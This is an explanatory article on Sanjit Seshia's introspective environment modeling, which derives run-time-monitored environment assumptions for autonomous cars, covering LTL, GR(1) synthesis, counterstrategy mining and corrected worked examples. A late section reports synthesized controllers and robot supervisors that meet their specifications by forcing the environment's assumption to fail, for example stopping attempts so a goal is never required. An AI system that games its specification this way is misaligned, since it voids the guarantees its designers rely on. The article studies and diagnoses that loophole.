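# Introspective Environment Modeling: Sanjit Seshia's proposal for AI systems that check the assumptions behind their safety guarantees

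## The problem of the unknown environment and what Seshia proposed

Introspective environment modeling (IEM) is an approach to proving that an AI-based machine, such as a self-driving car, is safe when nobody can write down everything the machine may meet. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it with two colleagues in 2016 and wrote a separate paper on it in 2019. The approach relies on the engineers' knowledge of the machine's design. Software analyses the controller and sensors to derive a condition on the surroundings that is enough to ensure safe behaviour, and the machine checks that condition for as long as it runs. "Introspection" here means the analysis of the machine's own workings, not self-awareness.

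The proposal comes out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to verification: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a specification Φ, the property S ought to have. A program called a verifier works out whether S, running inside E, satisfies Φ. It sometimes supplies a proof if Φ holds, and usually supplies a counterexample, a particular run of the system in which Φ fails, if it doesn't. Testing tries only some runs, whereas a proof covers every run that the model of E allows. If that model leaves out lorries shedding their loads, a car may still crash when this happens on a real road, even though the proof is valid.

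For a long time this mattered little, because formal methods succeeded mainly where E was easy to model. The usual example is a device driver, the software through which an operating system runs a disk or a printer. Anything outside the driver can affect it only through a fixed interface. The engineer does not need to know which requests will arrive or in what order, and normally lets the model of E do anything at any time, subject to a few constraints. Such a model is over-approximate, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do and may include more, so a proof that holds for the model also holds for the real environment. The drawback is that the verifier occasionally reports a false bug, because the failure it found depends on something impossible.

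This practice fails in rush-hour traffic for two reasons. First, nobody can list all the variables that matter, so the interface can't be complete. The car's sensors give noisy readings of only part of its surroundings, and a patch of ice affects the tyres even if no camera detects it. Second, over-approximation is no longer harmless, even when the variables are known. If the other cars may do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car under study, so the verifier reports an accident for every design. Seshia and colleagues expect so many spurious reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Verification requires a description of the surroundings, but designers often turn to machine learning because the surroundings are too complicated to describe.

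### Three kinds of ignorance

In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty a designer may have about a system's environment. The mildest is uncertainty about parameters, where the designer knows there is a car ahead and has the equations for its motion but lacks a number in them, such as the car's maximum braking force. Under uncertainty about dynamics, the designer knows which cars are there but has no equations for how they move. Under uncertainty about variables, the designer does not even know what is there.

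In *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a talk to dependability researchers, Seshia (2021) paired each kind of unknown with a remedy, in order of increasing difficulty. For unknown parameters, he recommended probabilistic programs. His group writes these in its own language, Scenic, where a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that describes a badly parked car turned left or right at a random angle. From this program, the Scenic software generates as many concrete scenes as a simulator needs.

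The remedy for unknown dynamics is to learn models from data and interaction. For instance, the Berkeley researchers put human subjects in driving simulators and used the recordings to model how drivers behave.

IEM is the remedy for unknown variables, which need a separate remedy because the other two work only for variables that someone has already listed. A Scenic program can vary the angle of a parked car because somebody thought to include parked cars, and a learned model of drivers predicts the movements of a driver whom the car has already identified.

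The pairing changed between 2019 and 2021. In the 2019 paper, Seshia left unknown parameters to machine learning and system identification (fitting a model's constants to measurements), and gave IEM both unknown dynamics and unknown variables. In the 2021 talk, he gave IEM only the unknown variables. A demonstration in which the designer knows every car on the road, but not how each will move, could therefore count as a success for IEM under the 2019 scope but not under the 2021 one.

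### Working outwards from the system

Ordinary verification takes S, E and Φ and checks whether S meets Φ in E. IEM starts with S and Φ but without a model of E, and looks for the environments in which S would meet Φ. The result is an environment assumption Ψ (written A in the 2017 text), a condition such that S meets Φ whenever Ψ holds. The designer still doesn't know what the car will encounter on the road, but the car can now check whether Ψ holds there.

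Seshia and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Checking this requirement, Φ, takes a first set of sensors that measure the car's distance from those objects. Suppose the car also tracks the traffic lights, the number and speeds of nearby vehicles, and whether people are driving them, and estimates what those people intend. Ψ is then a condition on all these readings and the car's internal state, and as long as it is true, the distance stays above the minimum. In the 2019 paper's worked example, Ψ amounts to a limit on how fast two neighbouring cars may move sideways.

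This scheme still requires modelling, but much of it shifts to the sensors, because a condition on sensor readings protects the car only if we know how those readings relate to the world. Seshia grants that realistic models of sensor noise and error are hard to build, but he argues for the shift because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. That seems right, though it does not settle how good the sensor models have to be.

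Both Φ and Ψ need an exact language, and much of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of states, each a snapshot of the system and its readings at one step. LTL adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "not" (written ¬) and "if … then" (written →). G p, "always p", means that p holds now and at every later step; X p, "next p", that it holds one step from now; and F p, "eventually p", that it holds now or at some later step. A designer might specify G(d > 5), which requires the distance d to the nearest object to exceed five metres at every step. The designer might also assume G(near → ¬X stopped), which restricts the behaviour of the car ahead so that whenever it is near, it is not at a standstill one step later. A program can check this assumption by comparing each state with the one before it, and any violation occurs at a definite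 step. A monitor could never report that F p alone had failed, because p might still come true later.

### What Ψ has to satisfy

Seshia makes four demands on the assumption, and each is fairly easy to meet if one ignores the rest.

Ψ must be sufficient, meaning that S meets Φ whenever Ψ holds. The assumption "There are no other vehicles, people or objects anywhere" would be sufficient for most cars. But Ψ must also be as weak as possible, meaning that it rules out as few environments as it can, because the car raises a false alarm in every harmless environment that Ψ excludes.

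An assumption must also take little time and memory to check, because the check runs on board and in real time. Seshia asks that both grow more slowly than the record of past readings, and ideally stay constant. The assumption about the car ahead meets this requirement easily because checking it requires only one earlier snapshot.

The remaining requirement is that Ψ fail well before Φ does, early enough for the car to brake, change to a more cautious mode or call on a human driver. Φ itself would be trivially sufficient as the assumption, and nothing weaker would be. If Φ concerns a measured distance, it is also easy to check. But the alarm would sound only at the moment of the collision. An assumption that fails two seconds before a possible crash must also fail in situations that would have ended well, so it has to be stronger than the weakest sufficient assumption.

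When a human operator is involved, Seshia and colleagues would also like software to be able to translate Ψ into an explanation the operator can understand. A driver about to take the wheel could then learn which condition has failed, and engineers could later use the same information for debugging. In the 2017 text, Seshia and colleagues write that because monitoring must take little computation and humans must understand the assumption, "one may need to settle for a stronger assumption" than the ideal. The guarantee still holds, since a stronger assumption is still sufficient, but the car becomes less useful because it will hand over or slow down more often than it has to. How much more often has to be measured, and the definition of IEM sets no limit on it.

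Once Ψ has failed, S no longer has to meet Φ, but it must notice the failure and act to preserve a smaller core of safety requirements. Seshia also sees a use for Ψ before the car drives. The assumptions show exactly where the system is vulnerable, so they are useful in the assurance case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

### From assumption mining to an agenda

Most of the ingredients existed before 2016. In 2008, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Barbara Jobstmann studied how to find minimal assumptions about an environment. In 2011, Wenchao Li, Lili Dworkin and Seshia introduced a way to "mine" assumptions from the strategies an environment can use to defeat a controller. Automated cars could already monitor and update a model of the world as they drove, though people typically built the model's structure by hand.

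Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia combined the two lines of work in 2014, when they designed controllers that hand a car over to its human driver. This setting explains much about the later requirements. A handover is useful only if the car can detect from its own readings that one is needed, requests it in time, and does not make such requests too often. The four researchers took these criteria from a statement by the American road-safety regulator. To Seshia's knowledge, this was the first work to require that the assumptions be efficient to monitor.

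In July 2016 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry made the idea part of a wider programme in the first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. They kept revising the paper until 2020. By "Verified AI" they mean the goal of building AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. They name five obstacles to this goal and propose a principle for addressing each.

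| Challenge | Principle |
|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Introspect on the system, and actively gather data |
| Writing a formal specification | Specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system, and find quantitative ways to specify learned components |
| Modelling systems that learn | Develop abstractions of learned components, and draw explanations from them |
| Computing power for training, testing and verification | Create randomized and quantitative formal methods |
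| Designing systems that are correct from the start | Build components from examples under a formal specification, and combine checks at design time with checks at run time |

IEM relies on the principle about specification. A requirement that the car keep its distance from every object is easy to state, whereas nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. An analysis can work backwards from this kind of Φ, a requirement on the whole car. In *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS* (cyber-physical systems, which join software to physical machinery), Seshia (2017) summarizes the method as identifying the interface between system and environment and finding the weakest assumptions on that interface that guarantee safety. He cites only the 2014 paper for the method there.

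The 2019 paper, written for a conference on run-time verification, stated the principle as a formal problem. A shorter, rewritten version of the agenda appeared in July 2022 as *Toward Verified AI*, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. This version has three principles for each challenge, fifteen in all, and it confines IEM to unknown variables, as the 2021 talk had done. Gathering data to model human behaviour becomes a separate principle. The requirements on Ψ are somewhat stricter, since it must now be efficient to generate as well as to monitor, and the monitor must work from the sensors and other sources of information actually available. The three authors replaced the remark about settling for a stronger assumption with a description of IEM as "highly non-trivial", given the number of requirements and the need for good sensor models.

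In 2017 they wrote that extracting monitorable assumptions was feasible in simple cases and needed more research to become practical. The 2022 text repeats this assessment almost word for word, citing only the 2014 paper in support, but it gives IEM a more definite role. Existing frameworks for switching a machine to a trusted backup covered only particular classes of system or needed people to design the monitors by hand, and the 2022 text lists IEM among the methods that could address these limitations.

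Calls for run-time checks have since appeared in a broader AI safety programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, with Seshia among the core authors, propose that AI systems carry quantitative safety guarantees, which a verifier derives from a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. They warn that the assumptions in a world model may hold only part of the time, and conclude that its relevant parts should be open to audit or run-time monitoring. In their example of an automated car, they go further and call for monitors that check the world model's assumptions about the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive, and for backup action before trouble occurs if those assumptions fail. Because shutting down a moving car's controller would itself be dangerous, they also want a trustworthy backup that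 can bring the car to a safe state. These proposals agree with IEM about what should happen on the road, but their definition of a guaranteed safe system does not require anyone to derive the assumptions from the system itself. In the car example, the assumptions belong to a world model that experts partly write and software partly learns or infers, so the monitors check whatever that model assumes.

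## Stating the problem for a given system

Seshia's formal version of the problem takes a model of the sensors as input, in addition to the system and the specification. The specification may refer only to things the system can measure or control.

The system S is a transition system, a mathematical machine that moves from state to state in steps separated by some short time Δ. Its definition lists the possible states, the states in which S may start, the readings its sensors can deliver and the commands it can send to the steering and brakes. It also includes two relations, one specifying which states may follow a given state and reading, and the other specifying which commands S may issue. A car's state might include its speed and whether the controller is cruising or braking. A reading that shows an object entering the lane would move the controller from cruising to braking.

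Seshia defines the sensor model Σ as the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically generate in some environment. Σ excludes, for example, a sequence that shows a lorry 50 m ahead at one step and 5 m ahead a few milliseconds later. An environment is consistent with Σ if it produces only sequences in Σ. Seshia uses this definition because the designer does not know every possible state of the surroundings. With that knowledge, Σ could instead map each state to the readings it may produce.

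The designer ultimately wants the system to satisfy Φ*, a property of the world. In Seshia's example, Φ* requires the distance between the car and every object to always stay above zero. The car can't check this because it has no complete list of objects. Seshia therefore replaces Φ* with a property Φ that covers only the objects the car's sensors detect, and only for the next τ seconds. The operator G ("always") becomes G[0,τ].

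Given S, Σ and Φ, the problem is then to find a condition Ψ on the car's state, readings and commands such that S satisfies Ψ → Φ in every environment consistent with Σ.

### The hidden pedestrian

A solution guarantees Φ, and only the designer can ensure that Φ is good enough. The paper's Proposition 1 states that in every environment consistent with Σ, a system that satisfies Φ also satisfies Φ*. Seshia doesn't prove the proposition but presents it as a relation that must hold between the two specifications, so whoever chooses Φ and Σ must make sure that it does.

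A child may be standing behind a parked van, where no sensor can detect her. If Φ covers only the objects detected at the start of the τ seconds, the child can step out after half a second and the car can hit her half a second later while Φ remains true, because the car kept its distance from everything on the original list. Φ* is false, so Proposition 1 fails. If the designer instead updates the list at every instant, Φ becomes false at the moment of impact, as it should, but Ψ can't give any warning before the child steps out. Until then, the readings are the same as on a street with no child, so a Ψ that holds on that street also holds here.

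A more accurate list of possible readings would not help. Both streets produce sequences in Σ, and Σ contains no information about what stood behind the van. The designer has to add a claim about the world, such as that anything able to reach the car's path is visible. In his own example, Seshia assumes that the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, covers the whole scene because its range is 300 m. But even within that range, any of the cars in the scene could block the lidar's view of a person crossing between them.

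One such case occurred in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. According to NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its technology detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that account is right, the sensors worked, but a requirement restricted to detected objects would not have covered the child until the car was too close to stop.

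One repair is to treat every place the sensors can't see as occupied. The car must then always be able to stop before the van's far edge. If its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, it can drive at 10 m/s when the edge is 10 m away and at 4.5 m/s when the edge is 2 m away, and it must have stopped by the time it reaches the edge. For the car to get past, the designer has to assume something about people nobody can see. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) accept this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, require a car to plan for hidden road users but let it assume that they keep to reasonable speeds and that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not jump into the road. These assumptions let traffic flow, but no monitor can check them before the person comes into view, so they do not meet Seshia's requirements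 for Ψ.

### Answers that solve the problem and are useless

Without further constraints, the problem has trivial solutions. One is Ψ = false, because an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true, so every system satisfies false → Φ. A car with this assumption would signal an alarm from the moment it started and would never drive. Another solution is Ψ = Φ, since every system also satisfies Φ → Φ.

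Two of Seshia's four demands on Ψ, that monitoring use few computing resources and that it give early warning, are side conditions on the formal problem. With a reading every 5 milliseconds, the record of past steps grows by 720,000 entries an hour, so a monitor that reread all of it at each step would soon fall behind. Checking a limit on the current speed of nearby cars requires only the latest few readings, whereas checking that "no vehicle that the car has overtaken comes into view again" requires remembering every vehicle seen so far.

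The early-warning requirement rules out Ψ = Φ. But Ψ = false satisfies both side conditions, because it is trivial to evaluate and is always violated long before any collision. Only the requirement that Ψ be the weakest assumption excludes it, and Seshia states that requirement elsewhere in the paper, not in the formal problem or its side conditions. Anyone who implements the formal definition should therefore add that requirement.

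Ψ may also mention the car's own commands, which creates another loophole. If the controller never uses the hazard lights, "the hazard lights are on at every step" is a sufficient assumption for any Φ, because it is never true. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) faced the same problem in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, where they derived assumptions from a specification alone, before any system was built. They require that some environment can make the assumption true whatever the system does. Without this rule, a program that designs the controller can succeed by making the assumption false instead of meeting the guarantee. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a system built to satisfy "assumption implies guarantee" need not meet the guarantee on runs where the assumption fails.

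If the controller has not yet been chosen, there may also be no single weakest sufficient assumption. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a system that must either keep a signal on until event a occurs or keep it off until event b occurs. Assuming that a will occur is sufficient, and so is assuming that b will occur. The weaker assumption that one of them will occur is not enough, because the right signal depends on which one, and the system can't determine that in advance.

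### The lidar example

Seshia solves one small instance by hand. An automated car drives at 20 m/s (45 mph) in an empty lane. Five cars, A to E, move slowly in a line in the lane to its right, and any of them may pull out. The designer doesn't know how these cars will behave, but the lidar measures their positions and speeds perfectly. Lanes are 3 m wide and cars are at most 2 m wide, so a car in the middle of its lane has at least half a metre on each side, and two such cars in adjacent lanes have at least 1 m between them.

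Seshia takes a braking distance of 40 m, within the 24 to 48 m he gives as typical, and concludes that the car can stop in 2 seconds. He sets τ to 2 accordingly. The resulting assumption is

G[0,Δ] (v_A < 1 and v_B < 0.5),

where v_A and v_B are the sideways speeds of cars A and B in metres per second. Cars C, D and E are further away than the braking distance and need no limit.

The 2-second figure is wrong because it is the time a car takes to cover 40 m at a constant 20 m/s. A car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s averages 10 m/s, so it takes 4 seconds to stop in 40 m, decelerating at 5 m/s². A Φ that covers only the next 2 seconds therefore ends when the car has travelled 30 m and is still moving at 10 m/s.

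The limits also need correcting. The paper does not give the positions of A and B, but its figures can be reproduced exactly by assuming that A is 20 m ahead and B 40 m ahead, that neither moves forward, and that each must take longer to cross the 1 m gap than the automated car takes to arrive. If the car brakes at a constant rate, it covers 20t − 2.5t² metres in t seconds, so it arrives later and the limits are lower.

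| Car | Distance ahead | Arrival at constant speed | Limit in the paper | Arrival under braking | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m | 1 s | 1 m/s | 1.17 s | 0.85 m/s |
| B | 40 m | 2 s | 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 0.25 m/s |

Braking makes the limits stricter because it gives the other cars more time to move into the automated car's path. Car A could drift sideways at 0.9 m/s, within the paper's limit, and be in the way when the braking car arrived. Car B is a borderline case because the automated car stops just as it reaches B.

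The answer also depends on the slow lane's speed. If its cars move forward at 5 m/s, the automated car draws level with A after 2 seconds, and A's limit falls to 0.5 m/s. The automated car never reaches B, so B needs no limit. These corrections support Seshia's complaint that the example took "somewhat tedious manual reasoning" and his view that software should do it, but they don't undermine the idea of IEM.

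### From one reading to a whole stop

Even with the right numbers, Ψ covers only the interval Δ, a few milliseconds, whereas Φ covers the whole time the car needs to stop. A driver holding a steady course now may swerve half a second later. Seshia notes that the car must re-evaluate the conditions at every step, but this is enough only if the car can still avoid a collision by braking when a condition first fails.

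In this example it may not. Suppose A has no sideways speed at one reading and then accelerates sideways at 2 m/s². A passes the paper's limit of 1 m/s after half a second. By then the automated car is 10 m from A and needs 40 m to stop. The car reaches A about half a second later at 17 m/s, when A has moved 1.07 m sideways and has just entered the car's path. The monitor worked correctly, and every reading before the alarm satisfied Ψ.

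A limit on how sharply other cars may accelerate sideways is still missing. The industry standard IEEE 2846-2022 includes such limits among the assumptions about other road users that a designer must consider. For a road user alongside the car, the standard's minimum set covers sideways speed, acceleration and braking, the angle of travel and the amount of wandering within the lane. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, estimated values for these limits from almost three hours of drone recordings on a university campus in Aachen. In 2,832 cases of a vehicle alongside, the highest sideways speed was 0.31 m/s and the highest sideways acceleration was 1.18 m/s².

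If A may accelerate sideways at 1.18 m/s² for the 1.17 seconds before the braking car arrives, it can cover 0.81 m of the gap from a standing start. Its current sideways speed must then be below about 0.16 m/s, rather than 0.85 m/s. That is roughly half the highest sideways speed in the Aachen data, where the vehicles were on parallel paths and none was cutting in, so a monitor with this limit could raise an alarm when a driver is only wandering slightly. The comparison is rough, since those vehicles were oncoming and the speed limit was 50 km/h. For a car standing 30 m ahead, no limit on current speed is low enough, because the automated car takes 2 seconds to get there and the other car can move 2.4 m sideways in that time even if it has no sideways speed now.

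The designer must therefore either slow the car down or assume more about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance by assuming that two cars may accelerate towards each other for a fixed response time, but must then both brake sideways at some minimum rate. Their proof goes step by step through time. No crash can happen while the distance is safe, and at the first unsafe moment the prescribed response is still enough to prevent one, provided that the other driver also follows the rules. Any Ψ that a car checks one reading at a time needs such an argument, and Seshia's example lacks one.

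### The sensor model

These calculations assume a perfect lidar. Suppose instead that it locates the side of a car to within 2 cm. Two readings 5 milliseconds apart can then differ by 4 cm even if that car has not moved, which would look like a sideways speed of 8 m/s. Over a window of 0.2 seconds, the same error looks like 0.2 m/s, which still exceeds car A's limit of 0.16 m/s, and the longer window delays the alarm. Whether the car can monitor Ψ at all therefore depends on its sensor.

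If Σ includes sequences that the sensors could never produce, the analysis has to account for them, and Ψ becomes stronger than necessary. This causes false alarms but leaves the guarantee intact. If Σ omits something that does happen, such as a reading that drops out in heavy rain, the guarantee does not apply where that happens, and the monitor may be unable to detect it.

As Seshia points out, there are far fewer sensor types than environments, but modeling them is a bigger task than this suggests because a sensor's errors depend on its surroundings. A model of one lidar has to cover fog, spray, glass and dark clothing, so Σ still has to capture some of the variety of environments. The designer can reuse this work across many vehicles and roads.

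For *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on the control, verification and run-time assurance of machines that combine software with physical parts. Of the 637 subject labels they attached to these assumptions, 8.5 per cent concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8 per cent for the mathematical model of the system and its learned parts. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception had a smaller share among the assumptions behind safety than among those behind feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

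These figures describe what papers report, which may differ from what engineers do. Li and colleagues warn that their broad label for modelling may have included some assumptions about sensors, that their selection probably under-represents work on perception, and that page limits may explain some omissions. The survey also doesn't test whether sensors are easier to model than environments. But it suggests that a designer who adopts IEM can't expect to find many ready-made sensor models in the literature on guarantees.

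The survey also lists Seshia's 2019 paper among existing ways of specifying assumptions that it calls "insufficiently expressive", but doesn't explain why. One limitation is clear from the definition of Σ, which either includes a sequence of readings or excludes it. So a lidar that loses one reading in a million must count either as one that may lose readings at any time or as one that never does. Seshia expects the problem statement to extend to models with probabilities, but leaves that to future work.

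Li and colleagues ask researchers to state limits on noise, delay and lost readings, as well as minimum detection rates for objects that matter to safety. As an example, they cite a 2021 paper in which Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay prove safety on the condition that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. This condition fits Seshia's definition of Σ because it specifies a set of permitted sequences, and a monitor can check it by recording which of the last m measurements arrived.

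## Computing the assumption from the environment's winning moves

Seshia's 2019 paper offers one algorithm for finding Ψ, which Li, Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014 in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*. The algorithm is for cars that drive themselves most of the time and occasionally need their driver. It starts from a specification and produces the controller and Ψ together, so the "introspection" covers the rules for how the car may move, not an existing controller.

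### Synthesis as a game

In controller synthesis, a program builds a controller from a specification by treating the task as a game between the system and the environment. At each step the environment picks the next inputs, such as the positions of other cars, and the system responds with its outputs, such as its own next position. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it against every series of environment moves, and that strategy is the controller. If the specification is unrealizable, the environment has a counterstrategy, a plan that forces a violation whatever the system does.

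For LTL in general, settling this question can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Li and colleagues therefore use GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose specifications have the form "assumptions → guarantees". Each side may contain only conditions on the starting state, rules about each step and the next, and conditions that must come true infinitely often, written G F p. Synthesis then takes time polynomial in the number of game states, although each extra yes-or-no variable can double that number.

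A designer who knows little about the environment usually writes an unrealizable specification, because nothing in it rules out the worst possible behavior by other cars. Li and colleagues use the resulting counterstrategy as a list of moves to watch for. The counterstrategy fails if the environment never makes certain moves on the list, so the assumption that the environment never makes them is a candidate for Ψ.

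### From the counterstrategy to Ψ

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The program checks whether the specification is realizable. If so, Ψ is simply "true" and the car needs no monitor.
2. Otherwise it computes a counterstrategy and draws it as a graph. Each node is a state of the game, plus anything the counterstrategy has to remember. An edge joins two nodes if the counterstrategy can choose an input, and the system can legally respond, so that the game moves from one to the other.
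3. It marks the nodes that doom the system. At a node with no outgoing edge, the environment's next input leaves the system without a legal response. On a cycle, the environment can keep the game going round forever, so that something the system must do infinitely often stops happening.
4. It contracts each group of nodes that can all reach one another into a single node, which leaves a graph without cycles.
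5. It rules out late warnings by discarding every state from which the environment can reach a doomed node in fewer than T steps.
6. It gives each remaining edge a weight and finds a minimum cut, the cheapest set of edges whose removal separates the starting states from failure.
7. It turns each edge in the cut into a clause G(a → ¬X b), "after a, the environment does not do b next". Here a describes the state where the edge begins, and b is the environment's next input. Ψ is all these clauses joined by "and".

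The program then adds Ψ to the assumptions and synthesizes a controller. In step 5, an implementation must keep the edges that lead into the discarded states. Otherwise there would be nothing to cut in the 2014 paper's examples.

The weight of an edge from node i to node j is 1 if j is doomed, and otherwise

pen(i) × len(i) / c(i).

Here len(i) is the number of steps from i to the nearest doomed node, and c(i) is the number of moves that the counterstrategy allows at i. The designer chooses the penalty pen(i) so that the weight stays below 1. An alarm far from failure has a larger weight because the human has to drive for longer. Dividing by c(i) reflects the chance that the environment makes a particular move, if it picks among the allowed moves at random.

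Suppose the environment has three possible opening moves, each leading to a different state. All three states lead to the same next state, from which one more move leads to failure.

| Where to cut | Edges | Weight of each | Total if pen = 0.2 | Total if pen = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening moves | 3 | pen × 3/3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Second moves | 3 | pen × 2/1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Last move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

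With T = 1 and a penalty of 0.2, the program cuts the opening moves, so the alarm sounds three steps before failure. If the penalty is 0.4, it cuts the last move instead. With T = 2, it cannot cut the last move, so it cuts the opening moves at either penalty.

This calculation uses no traffic data. The count c(i) covers only moves in the counterstrategy, all of which serve to defeat the system, and the formula treats them as equally likely. Li and colleagues note that a designer could substitute other probabilities. With equal probabilities, a low-weight cut may still lead to many alarms on a real road.

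### What the theorem guarantees

By Theorem 1 of the 2014 paper, the algorithm returns either a fully automatic controller or a controller with a monitor. The monitor uses only past and current information and raises an alarm at least T steps before any doomed state. The controller works correctly until the alarm and for T − 1 steps afterwards. The paper calls the result "minimally intervening", but it is minimal only relative to the chosen weights. A minimum cut is the lowest-weight way to defeat one counterstrategy, which is not the same as the weakest sufficient assumption.

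The theorem requires the counterstrategy to force a violation as quickly as possible, because otherwise the distances in the graph could overstate the time left. It also requires every starting state to be at least T steps from failure. The algorithm assumes a single counterstrategy graph. If the environment has another way to win after the first cut, the program has to repeat the procedure, and a series of minimum cuts need not give the minimum overall.

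T is measured in steps, so its value in seconds depends on the model. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If a step lasted half a second, T would have to be 5 to cover the slowest of these drivers.

### Following a car

The worked example has a road of ten squares in two lanes, even numbers in one and odd numbers in the other. The automated car A starts on square 4. It has to follow car B, which is directly ahead on square 6, while car C is behind A in the other lane, on square 1. In one step, A and C can advance up to two squares and B only one. A must avoid collisions and keep B in sight from each step to the next, so it can fail even without a collision, by losing sight of B.

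Car C can force a failure in one step when B is on 8, C is on 5 and A is on either 4 or 6. If A is on 6, for instance, C is beside it and can pull into square 8 as B moves on, hiding B and blocking A's path.

With T = 1, the program produces a Ψ with three clauses. The first is

G((A = 4 and B = 6 and C = 1) → ¬X(B = 8 and C = 5)).

The other two begin with the same positions and forbid different next moves.

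| Forbidden next positions | What the cars would have done |
|---|---|
| B on 8, C on 5 | B moves up one square and C two, which creates the dangerous position at once |
| B on 6, C on 3 | B stays put and C draws level with A |
| B on 6, C on 5 | B stays put and C draws level with B |

The cut includes the last two moves because the counterstrategy can still force a failure after them, even though they do not create a dangerous position immediately. But on a real road, a car often draws level while the one ahead is standing still, so this monitor could raise many unnecessary alarms, and neither paper measures how many.

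The example also shows that the method can give little warning. Its starting position is one step from a dangerous position, so the theorem does not cover T = 2 in this case.

Car A also could not check this Ψ with its sensors. It sees up to two squares ahead, and from its starting position it sees squares 3 to 6. All three clauses begin with C on square 1, behind A and out of view. The game gives the controller every car's position as an input and uses the limited view only to decide whether A can see B. Seshia acknowledges that the sensor model is "highly simplified", but here the simplification produces an assumption that breaks his rule that Ψ must depend on what the system can measure.

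He also notes that the method works only where dividing the world into cells makes sense for planning, and that listing the graph node by node does not scale. Twenty yes-or-no variables already allow about a million states. Symbolic methods, which represent whole sets of states by formulas, can handle much larger problems. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, used one to establish, in about 20 seconds on average, that a quadcopter specification with 175 such variables was realizable. But they were not computing minimum cuts, and Li and colleagues left a symbolic version of their own algorithm to future work.

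Even so, the 2014 algorithm went beyond earlier ways of mining assumptions by restricting Ψ to clauses about two consecutive states, so that monitoring takes little computation, and by building the lead time and the penalty for a handover into the search. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann had removed edges from the game graph and then required the environment to take some of the remaining ones fairly. Alur, Moarref and Topcu had developed the 2011 counterstrategy method further in 2013. None of them had aimed to limit the computation needed for monitoring.

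### Controllers that make the assumption fail

Because the clauses of Ψ can mention the system's own outputs, a synthesized controller may satisfy the formula by making the environment break an assumption, which is the loophole that Chatterjee and colleagues ruled out in 2008.

The small example that Li and colleagues use to explain their algorithm has a related fault. The environment controls a variable x and must make it false infinitely often. The system controls y, must keep it false whenever x is false, and must make it true infinitely often. The environment wins by keeping x false forever. The minimum cut gives three clauses, one for each combination of x and y that the system's rule permits, and each clause requires x to be true at the next step. Together they keep x true from the second step on, which contradicts the original assumption. A controller that never makes y true would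 then satisfy the formula, and any environment that meets the original assumption will also set off the alarm.

Maoz and Ringert devised a test, called the well-separation check, that detects such specifications. It removes all the system's rules and gives the system an impossible goal. If the system can still win from some state that the environment can reach, it must be winning by making an assumption fail. The example above fails this test, because the system can keep y false and wait. Neither the 2014 algorithm nor Seshia's version includes the check.

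Conner and colleagues built the check into software that synthesizes supervisors for robots. A supervisor chooses the robot's next action and then learns whether the action succeeded. In one version of the specification, a flag is set when an action starts and cleared only when it succeeds. The assumption is that, infinitely often, either the flag is clear or the action succeeds. But after a failure, the supervisor can stop attempting the action. The action can then never succeed, the flag stays set, and the environment cannot satisfy the assumption, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal. In a simulated delivery task, one supervisor kept placing items forever and never moved the robot again. All 44 supervisors synthesized from this version for that task could enter a cycle from which the goal was unreachable.

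Every specification that led to such a trap had failed the well-separation check, but so had several that produced sound supervisors. Some specifications failed only because of their wording. Conner and colleagues took seven specifications with a rule that the robot carries one item at a time, and rewrote the rule to refer to the next state instead of the current one. Five of the seven then passed the check, although the synthesized strategies did not change. They therefore treat a failed check as a warning. A separate program inspects each finished strategy and blocks it if the goal can become unreachable.

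They also found a formulation that avoided the traps. It drops the assumption about success and instead weakens the guarantee, so that the supervisor must, infinitely often, either reach its goal or have an action fail. Without the flag, this version produced usable supervisors in all six of their comparisons. However, a supervisor whose actions keep failing never has to reach its goal.

### Revising the specification after a violation

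The environment may violate an assumption even if the controller cannot cause the violation, and the guarantees then no longer hold. In Li and colleagues' design, the car's driver takes over at this point, while other designs switch to a fallback controller. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) instead describes a program that revises the specification. Given a record of the violation, the program looks for a realizable specification that allows for what happened and weakens the original as little as possible.

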